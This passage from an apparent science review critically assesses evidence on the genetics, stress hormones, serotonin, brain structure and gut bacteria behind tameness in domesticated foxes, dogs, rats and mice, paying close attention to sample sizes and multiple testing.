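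*Homozygosity for Mobile Element Insertions Associated with WBSCR17* (Tandon, Ressler and colleagues, 2019) reports that the associations survived an adjustment for species. The adjustment removes the simplest form of the problem, but it leaves a comparison among 16 dogs and another among 8 wolves. A sample of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a variant only if the variant explains about 30 percent of the remaining variation in behaviour. The fox QTL at SorCS1 explains less than 3 percent. When researchers test many variants in so few animals, the variants that pass the threshold are likely to include false positives and exaggerated effects. The geneticist Adam Boyko said in Newsweek Pakistan's *New study finds extra-friendly dogs share genetic similarities* that the sample was small and a larger one was needed.

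The team also compared the four variants across breeds. The sample was 201 dogs from 13 breeds, according to the news service Inside Science. Breeds with a reputation for seeking attention tended to have more copies of the insertions in WBSCR17 and POM121. But every dog in a breed has the same breed reputation, so the comparison has closer to 13 independent observations than 201, and fewer than 13 if related breeds share both DNA and reputation.

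The difference in behaviour between dogs and wolves is better established than its genetic explanation. *The Effect of Domestication and Experience on the Social Interaction of Dogs* compares dogs and wolves with similar upbringings. When they could cuddle with a person, a typical dog spent 92 percent of the time in contact and a typical wolf 58 percent, although individual wolves ranged from 0 to 100 percent. These wolves had close bonds with people, so fear is not an obvious explanation. They may have been more interested in exploring the enclosure, but the study does not establish the animals' motives.

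The 2017 scores have a similar limitation. *Behavioural manifestations of human-directed social motivation in dogs* (2026) treats hypersociability as a hypothesis about domestication and borrows a framework from autism research that separates attention to others, reward from contact, and efforts to maintain a relationship. Looking at a person and staying nearby are reasonable signs of attention but weaker evidence that the animal finds contact rewarding.

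### How the insertions might affect genes

If the variants work like the human deletion, they should reduce the activity of genes in the region. In *Activity of Genes with Functions in Human Williams–Beuren Syndrome*, vonHoldt, Ji and colleagues (2018) suspected that cells silence the inserted DNA by methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags, and that this disturbs nearby genes. They measured methylation in blood from 22 dogs and 6 wolves. At the POM121 variant, it was 2 percent in animals without the insertion and 11 percent in those with one or two copies. At one WBSCR17 variant, it was 5 percent with no copies and 15 percent with two, while at the other it was 17 to 20 percent regardless of the number of copies. The GTF2I variant yielded too few readings to compare.

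They then analysed gene activity in the blood of 23 wolves from Yellowstone National Park. They tested nine insertions that varied among these wolves for associations with the activity of 24 genes, and found six with P values below 0.01. Two or three would be expected by chance, and one of the six failed the team's own statistical checks. Some insertions were associated with higher gene activity and others with lower. In the strongest of the other five associations, wolves with an insertion in WBSCR17 had higher activity of that gene, the opposite of what a deletion would produce. The abstract lists GTF2I among the affected genes, but none of the six associations involves its activity.

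In *Canine hyper-sociability structural variants associated with altered three-dimensional chromatin state*, Tandon, Kubinyi and colleagues (2024) examined brainstem tissue from six male dogs aged 12 to 16. Three had one copy of the GTF2I insertion and three had none. DNA folds inside the cell, and a folded loop can bring a distant control sequence into contact with a gene. In the dogs with the insertion, the DNA around it touched the beginning of GTF2I. The other dogs lacked this contact.

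Total GTF2I activity did not differ between the two groups. Dogs with the insertion seemed to use one segment of the gene, exon 18, more often, which could change the form of the protein, but this result narrowly missed the team's significance threshold after correction for multiple tests. With three dogs in each group, the study could have missed a moderate change in total activity, but it found no evidence of the halved dose that people with the deletion have. If the variant affects behaviour through GTF2I, it may change which version of the protein the brain makes, or it may act earlier in life.

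Mice without GALNT17 develop more slowly, have abnormalities of the cerebellum and show autism-like behaviour, so losing the gene seems to make mice less social. An insertion that disabled it should then make a dog less friendly. Shepelev and colleagues nevertheless consider GALNT17 a good candidate for a role in domestication and emphasise that insertions can change the activity of several genes by altering how the region folds. If an insertion increased GALNT17 activity, as the wolf blood samples suggest, greater sociability would be consistent with the mouse result. But this mechanism would differ from the one in Williams-Beuren syndrome, and the evidence for it is a single association in the blood of 23 wolves.

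### Tests in larger groups of dogs

In a 2019 study, Tandon and colleagues genotyped 837 dogs and had behaviour questionnaires for 228 of them. Of the four variants, one of the WBSCR17 insertions, labelled Cfa6.6, best predicted distress when an owner was about to leave. In pet dogs over five years old, more copies of this insertion were associated with lower hypersociability (P = 0.002), the reverse of the 2017 result. There was no significant association in pets aged one to five. The GTF2I insertion was associated with less interest in strangers among dogs aged one to five, as expected from the 2017 study.

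Gnanadesikan and colleagues ran a much larger test with 1,001 Labradors, golden retrievers and crosses from Canine Companions for Independence, an American organisation that breeds and trains assistance dogs. Professional trainers and the volunteers who had raised the puppies filled in questionnaires, staff tested the dogs' reactions to a threatening stranger and a lifelike model dog, and 408 dogs also took tests of cognition and social behaviour. The statistical models adjusted for sex, breed mix, training region, relatedness and, in most cases, age. The table lists the associations whose 95 percent credible interval (the range with a 95 percent probability of containing the true value, under the model) excluded zero. The multipliers are the team's estimates converted into the change in odds for each additional insertion.

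| Variant | Gene | Insertion's link with sociability in 2017 | Associations in 1,001 assistance dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cfa6.6 | WBSCR17 | higher | aggression when corrected × 0.69 |
| Cfa6.7 | WBSCR17 | higher | separation problems × 1.36; strong reaction to model dog × 1.39 |
| Cfa6.66 | GTF2I | lower | separation problems × 0.68; aggression when corrected × 0.68; strong reaction to model dog × 0.69 |
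| Cfa6.83 | POM121 | higher | distraction by dogs × 0.65; aggression when corrected × 1.73 |

The results for separation problems fit the 2017 findings, because dogs with the supposedly more sociable variants of GTF2I and WBSCR17 coped worse with being alone. However, the team fitted 124 models, one for each pairing of four variants with 31 outcomes. Eight of the 124 intervals excluded zero, compared with about six expected by chance if no variant had any effect, or somewhat fewer given the team's cautious statistical assumptions. None of the eight concerns how long a dog looked at a person or stayed in contact with one, the measures closest to those of 2017, though fewer than half the dogs took those tests.

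The variants were also poor predictors of which dogs completed training. Each GTF2I insertion was associated with odds of success about 1.25 times as high, equivalent to raising a dog's chance from 50 to 56 percent, and the credible interval included no effect. The 2019 study linked the GTF2I insertion to more aggression towards strangers, while the larger study pointed towards less. Gnanadesikan and colleagues suggest that the earlier comparison of assistance dogs with pets may have reflected differences in ancestry. They caution that their own results may apply only to this breeding population.

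All these studies tested variants that vonHoldt's group had already selected, and she is an author of each. She has also filed a patent on genetic screening of assistance dogs. A genome-wide association study would be a more independent test, because it compares behaviour with variants across all the chromosomes without choosing a region in advance. Gnanadesikan and colleagues cite seven such studies of dogs, on traits that include boldness, fear, aggression and trainability. But they cite only work by vonHoldt and her collaborators as evidence that the Williams-Beuren region affects dog behaviour. This weakly suggests that the genome-wide studies did not identify the region. However, most such studies use single-letter variants, so they can miss an insertion unless one of those variants is nearby and usually inherited with it.

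Gnanadesikan and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Morrill and colleagues, *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes*, which found that behaviour is moderately heritable but that breed explains only 9 percent of its variation. This finding gives further reason to doubt comparisons that rely on breed reputations. It also fits Gnanadesikan and colleagues' expectation that many genes outside the region contribute to these traits.

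### The same region in foxes

In Kukekova's genome scan, the aggressive foxes, rather than the foxes bred for friendliness, had become nearly uniform in the Williams-Beuren region. If changes in this region made dogs seek people, the friendly foxes would be the more obvious place to look for similar changes.

One possible explanation is that changes to the region can either increase or decrease sociability, as they appear to in humans. Breeders who selected foxes for hostility might have favoured a variant that reduces interest in people. The region would then influence fox behaviour without explaining how the tame line became tame, but the scan alone is not enough to confirm this.

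The match could also be due to chance. If the fox region is about as long as the dog's, it covers around 20 of the scan's overlapping windows. If the aggressive line's 60 low-variation windows were scattered at random, there would be about a 12 percent chance of at least one falling in the region. The true chance is lower because low-variation windows tend to cluster, but the scan also produced enough matches with other candidate genes that one more is not surprising.

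The tame foxes came to seek human contact without a detectable loss of variation in the region that vonHoldt's group considers important for friendliness in dogs. The scan could have missed weaker selection there, especially if breeders favoured a variant carried on several haplotypes.

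## Stress hormones, serotonin and the brain

If tame foxes are less afraid of people, their bodies should also react less to people. Most of the evidence comes from the stress axis, which links the brain to the adrenal glands. Under stress, nerve cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, release corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH). CRH makes the pituitary gland release adrenocorticotropic hormone (ACTH) into the blood, and ACTH makes the adrenal glands release cortisol, which helps the body draw on its energy reserves. *Neurobiology of Aggressive Behavior* explains that cortisol then suppresses the release of CRH, which keeps the response from continuing indefinitely.

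### Cortisol in the three populations

After 12 generations of selection, the tame foxes had slightly more than half the resting level of corticosteroids (the group of hormones that includes cortisol) of a control group. Trut reports that this level had halved again after 28 to 30 generations.

In the latest test, from October 2026, Gulevich, Shikhevich and colleagues shut eight females from each of the tame, aggressive and unselected populations in animal carriers for ten minutes (*Effect of selection for behavior on the blood glucose level in foxes*). They took blood a week beforehand, immediately afterwards and two hours later. Cortisol rose in the unselected and aggressive foxes and had dropped again after two hours. In the tame foxes it did not rise significantly, and it was lower than in the other two groups at all three times. With eight foxes per group, a modest rise would often not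 reach statistical significance, so the tame foxes may have had a weak response rather than none.

The unselected foxes also responded to confinement, so the weak response must be a change in the tame line. The aggressive line may have changed too. In *The expression profile of genes associated with behavior, stress, and adult neurogenesis* (2023), Alexandrovich, Antonov and colleagues had a person hold each of 11 young males per population for 15 minutes. Cortisol rose least in the tame foxes, more in the unselected ones and most in the aggressive ones, so selection for aggression may have strengthened the response. Alternatively, as the team suggests, generations of farm life may have made the unselected foxes calmer, in which case they are no longer a good stand-in for the founders. Resting cortisol was lower in the tame males than in the aggressive ones, but did not differ significantly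 between tame and unselected males.

Both experiments required people to handle the foxes. The European review *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* lists handling stress among the main welfare problems of farmed foxes and gives a fearful temperament as one of its causes. Tame foxes might therefore have a less reactive stress axis in general, or they might just be less alarmed when a person picks them up. Resting cortisol is ambiguous in the same way, because a fox that fears people is under some stress every day on a farm.

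Testing the animals with a stressor that involved no people would help to separate these explanations. The choice of stressor can change which group responds more strongly. Alexandrovich and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats bred for high anxiety had a stronger hormonal response to confinement than rats bred for low anxiety, but a weaker response to an encounter with another rat.

Selection also affected other parts of the foxes' stress physiology. Gulevich and colleagues sampled 12 males and 10 females from each group and found lower resting blood glucose in tame foxes than in either of the other populations. They cite earlier work that found less norepinephrine, a fight-or-flight hormone, in the blood of tame foxes. Cortisol and norepinephrine both raise blood glucose, so the hormone differences may explain the glucose result.

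### The release of ACTH

Low cortisol could arise at any stage of the stress axis. A 2004 study from Novosibirsk found that tame foxes had less ACTH in their blood than aggressive foxes, but similar amounts in their pituitary glands. This suggested that tame foxes make as much ACTH but release less of it.

To look for the mechanism, Hekman, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Anterior Pituitary Transcriptome Suggests Differences in ACTH Release in Tame and Aggressive Foxes*, measured gene activity in the pituitaries of six tame and six aggressive males. Of 18,940 active genes, 346 differed between the lines, all by less than a factor of two. The gene for the protein from which cells make ACTH was equally active in both. The 346 included more genes than expected for two processes:

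- the formation of pseudopodia, extensions of the cell that help some pituitary cells reach blood vessels
- the regulation of cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule that helps to trigger the release of stored hormones

Hekman told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the tame foxes' glands may "be less efficient at getting those hormones into the bloodstream".

However, two genes for enzymes that make cyclic AMP were more active in the tame foxes, which on its own would suggest more hormone release. The team also remeasured nine genes with a second method. Eight differed in the same direction as before, but none of the nine differences was statistically significant. Hekman told Genes to Genomes, in an interview for *The fox and the cranium*, that the work was "a correlational study" and that the next step was to test living cells.

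Even if tame foxes do release less ACTH, the cause may be in the hypothalamus, since a normal pituitary releases less ACTH when it receives less CRH. Rosenfeld (2019) found 70 genes whose activity in the hypothalamus differed between tame and aggressive foxes. According to Simpson, these genes pointed to different biological processes than the pituitary results did. Neither study included unselected foxes, so the differences could come from changes in the aggressive line.

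Other domestic animals may have developed a weaker stress response through different genes. Simpson describes a study that compared the pituitaries of domestic chickens and their wild relatives. It also found differences in gene activity, but not in the same genes as in foxes. CRHR2, a gene for a CRH receptor that dampens the stress response, was more active in the domestic birds.

### Serotonin

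Serotonin carries signals between nerve cells, and Trut describes it as the main chemical that inhibits aggression in animals. In 1991 Nina Popova and other researchers in Novosibirsk reported more serotonin in the midbrain and hypothalamus of tame foxes, according to Scientific American's *Guest Post! Learning from Domesticated Foxes*. Trut adds that tame foxes' brains contained more of serotonin's main breakdown product, and more of the key enzyme for making serotonin, tryptophan hydroxylase, than those of a control group. Higher levels of all three suggest that the tame foxes were producing and using more serotonin rather than just storing more. But Trut gives neither the number of foxes nor the size of the differences, so it is hard to judge how reliable the differences are.

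Wang and colleagues found differences in serotonin receptor genes in the forebrain. This finding makes it more likely that selection affected the serotonin system, but it does not show how much serotonin is present.

If serotonin mainly restrains aggression, higher levels could explain why tame foxes do not bite, but not why they whine for attention. However, serotonin also affects brain development and many other behaviours, so these measurements cannot rule out an effect on social motivation.

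### Do the hormones make foxes tame?

Low levels of stress hormones might make foxes tame, or tame foxes might have low levels because people no longer frighten them. The same genes could also affect hormones and behaviour separately.

In foxes, corticosteroids rise sharply between two and four months of age. This surge cannot be what starts fear, because ordinary farm pups first show fear at about six weeks. Elite pups also seek human contact before the surge, when they are less than a month old. The surge might still strengthen or maintain fear. Trut found that pups from more strongly selected stock had the surge later and also became fearful later, which might suggest that the surge affects fear.

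The Novosibirsk institute also bred one line of rats for tameness and another for aggression. Alexandrovich and colleagues cite a 2014 study which found that, after more than 60 generations, the two lines no longer differed in their glucocorticoid response to stress (glucocorticoids are the group of corticosteroids that includes cortisol). One proposed explanation is that the aggressive rats' stress response weakened as they adapted. If so, a weak stress response is not enough to make a rat tame, because *A Comparison of Brain Gene Expression Levels in Domesticated and Wild Animals* reports that the aggressive rats still attacked fiercely when people tried to handle them after a similar number of generations. The review *Possible roles of neuropeptide/transmitter and autoantibody modulation in emotional problems and aggression* likewise links aggression to both high and low activity of the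 stress axis.

Albert, Carlborg and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic architecture of tameness in a rat model of animal domestication*, used a cross between these lines to test whether stress physiology and tameness are inherited together. They studied more than 700 rats from the cross and found two significant QTL for tameness, both of which overlapped with QTL for adrenal gland weight and anxiety-related behaviour. As with the fox crosses, this overlap is better evidence that the traits are connected than a difference between the two lines would be.

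But the overlap is compatible with all three explanations. A gene could change the adrenal glands and so make a rat calmer, or it could make the rat less fearful, and a lifetime of less stress could keep its adrenal glands smaller. A single gene could also affect both traits independently, or the stretch of chromosome could contain a separate gene for each.

A similar analysis of foxes would measure cortisol in second-generation hybrids, to see whether tameness and a weak stress response stay together once the chromosomes have recombined. The first-generation hybrids in the Finnish comparison were intermediate in behaviour, but that does not show whether the two traits stay together. Gulevich and colleagues found that friendlier foxes had lower blood glucose across their whole sample, but this does not show a shared inheritance either, because any two traits that differ between the original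 lines will be correlated in a sample that pools them.

The most direct test would be to change a fox's hormones and see whether its behaviour changed. *Neurobiology of Aggressive Behavior* reports that injections of ACTH fragments made mice fight more, independently of the release of corticosterone, the rodent counterpart of cortisol. ACTH might therefore affect behaviour in ways that cortisol measurements miss. But fighting another mouse differs from fearing people, and the result does not show whether less ACTH would make an animal seek human contact.

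### A gut bacterium and active tameness

One experiment did increase contact-seeking by changing something inside the animal. It used mice descended from eight wild strains. Researchers in Japan had divided these mice into two lines selected for approaching a human hand and two unselected lines. Biswa, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Increased abundance of Limosilactobacillus reuteri in the gut of selectively bred high-tameness mice*, tested 20 mice from each line in the 27th generation. To measure active tameness, an experimenter held a hand ten centimetres from the mouse for a minute, moving the fingers slightly. To measure passive tameness, the experimenter tried to touch the mouse for another minute.

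The selected mice spent more time touching the hand and also tolerated touch better, so selecting for approach had increased both kinds of tameness. They tended to have more oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, in their blood, but only one of the two selected lines differed significantly from its most closely related unselected line. Both selected lines also had more of the bacterium *Limosilactobacillus reuteri* in their guts than their most closely related unselected lines.

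The team then added bacteria to the drinking water of young unselected mice for three weeks, with 12 mice in each group. Mice given one strain of *L. reuteri* touched the hand for longer than mice given a salt solution or a different species of bacterium. They also had higher blood oxytocin than the salt-solution group. A second strain with an almost identical chromosome had no significant effect on either measure. The first strain did not clearly increase tolerance of touch or how long mice stayed on a hand.

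This suggests that active tameness can increase without a matching increase in passive tameness, which is hard to explain if approach is just the absence of fear. The evidence is still thin. The mice shared water in pairs, so 12 mice amount to only six independently treated cages, and the effect on contact was significant only at the 5 percent level. A mouse may also touch a moving hand out of curiosity rather than tameness. The team did not block oxytocin to see whether the effect disappeared, so the hormone could be a by-product of the change in behaviour.

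The result also raises the possibility that tame mothers pass on bacteria as well as genes. This probably doesn't explain most of the difference between the fox lines, because tame pups transplanted as embryos into aggressive vixens would have picked up the vixens' bacteria, yet they still ran to people. The pups' own genes could still influence which bacteria thrive in their guts.

### The hippocampus and brain scans

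The hippocampus takes part in memory and helps to regulate the stress axis. Alexandrovich and colleagues measured the activity of 13 genes in its upper and lower parts, known as dorsal and ventral, in seven tame, six aggressive and six unselected foxes. Three genes differed between the populations:

| Gene | Role | Part of the hippocampus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NR3C2 | receptor that responds to cortisol | ventral | higher in tame than in unselected foxes |
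| ADRA1A | receptor for norepinephrine | dorsal | higher in tame than in aggressive or unselected foxes |
| CYP26B1 | enzyme that breaks down a form of vitamin A | dorsal | higher in tame than in aggressive foxes |

The NR3C2 result is the easiest to interpret, because rodents with more of this receptor tend to be less anxious, which would fit a reduction in fear. But testing 13 genes in two places makes 26 comparisons, of which one or two would pass the 5 percent threshold by chance, and the team describes no correction for this. The three positive results also come from groups of only six or seven animals, so they are preliminary.

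The same paper cites a 2015 study by Huang and others that found that adult tame foxes formed more new nerve cells in the hippocampus than unselected foxes did. Stress usually slows the formation of these cells, so the difference could be a result of calmer lives as easily as a cause of tameness.

In *Neuromorphological Changes following Selection for Tameness and Aggression* (2021), Erin Hecht and colleagues compared whole-brain scans of 30 male foxes from the three populations. Both the tame and the aggressive foxes had more grey matter, the tissue that contains most nerve cell bodies, than the unselected foxes. Many of the same regions were enlarged in both lines, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotions.

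An enlargement found in both lines cannot by itself explain why one line approaches people and the other attacks them. It might be due to drift or to something the two breeding programmes had in common, such as selection for strong reactions to people, whether friendly or hostile. Comparing only the tame and aggressive foxes would have missed the enlargement. The team also found a pattern that matched behaviour more closely. In a network linking the prefrontal cortex and the cerebellum, the unselected foxes fell between the tame and aggressive ones in how the sizes of regions varied together. The network is therefore a candidate for further study, but a region's size does not show whether it affects fear, aggression or the desire for contact.

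### Hormones in dogs and wolves

Some writers on AI argue that, compared with wolves, dogs have lower resting cortisol, smaller adrenal glands and a stronger oxytocin response to people. A fair test would compare dogs and wolves raised in similar ways, because a pet dog and a captive wolf differ in almost everything that affects these hormones.

Gwendolyn Wirobski and colleagues made such a comparison in *Endocrine changes related to dog domestication* (2021) and found the opposite cortisol result. They measured hormones in the urine of hand-raised dogs and wolves living in packs of their own species, and the dogs had higher cortisol. This is evidence against the claim that dogs have lower cortisol whatever their circumstances. It does not show that domestication raised cortisol, since pack life may suit wolves better than dogs.

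Nobody appears to have compared the adrenal glands of dogs and wolves raised in the same way. Prolonged stress enlarges these glands, so a difference between pet dogs and captive wolves would be weak evidence of an inherited change.

The claim about oxytocin has more support. In *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds* (2015), Miho Nagasawa and colleagues observed 30 dogs with their owners and 11 wolves with people who had raised them. Oxytocin rose in the dogs that looked at their owners longest and in those owners. The wolves rarely looked people in the face, and their oxytocin did not rise. But only the dogs were pets, so the study could not separate the effects of domestication from those of daily life with people.

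Wirobski's hand-raised dogs had slightly more oxytocin than the wolves, but only among males. Her team then compared pet dogs with pack-living dogs and wolves after contact with people, in *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs' increased oxytocin release during social contact with humans* (2021). If the conclusion in its title is right, dogs acquire the oxytocin response largely by living with people, although domestication may have made them readier than wolves to acquire it.
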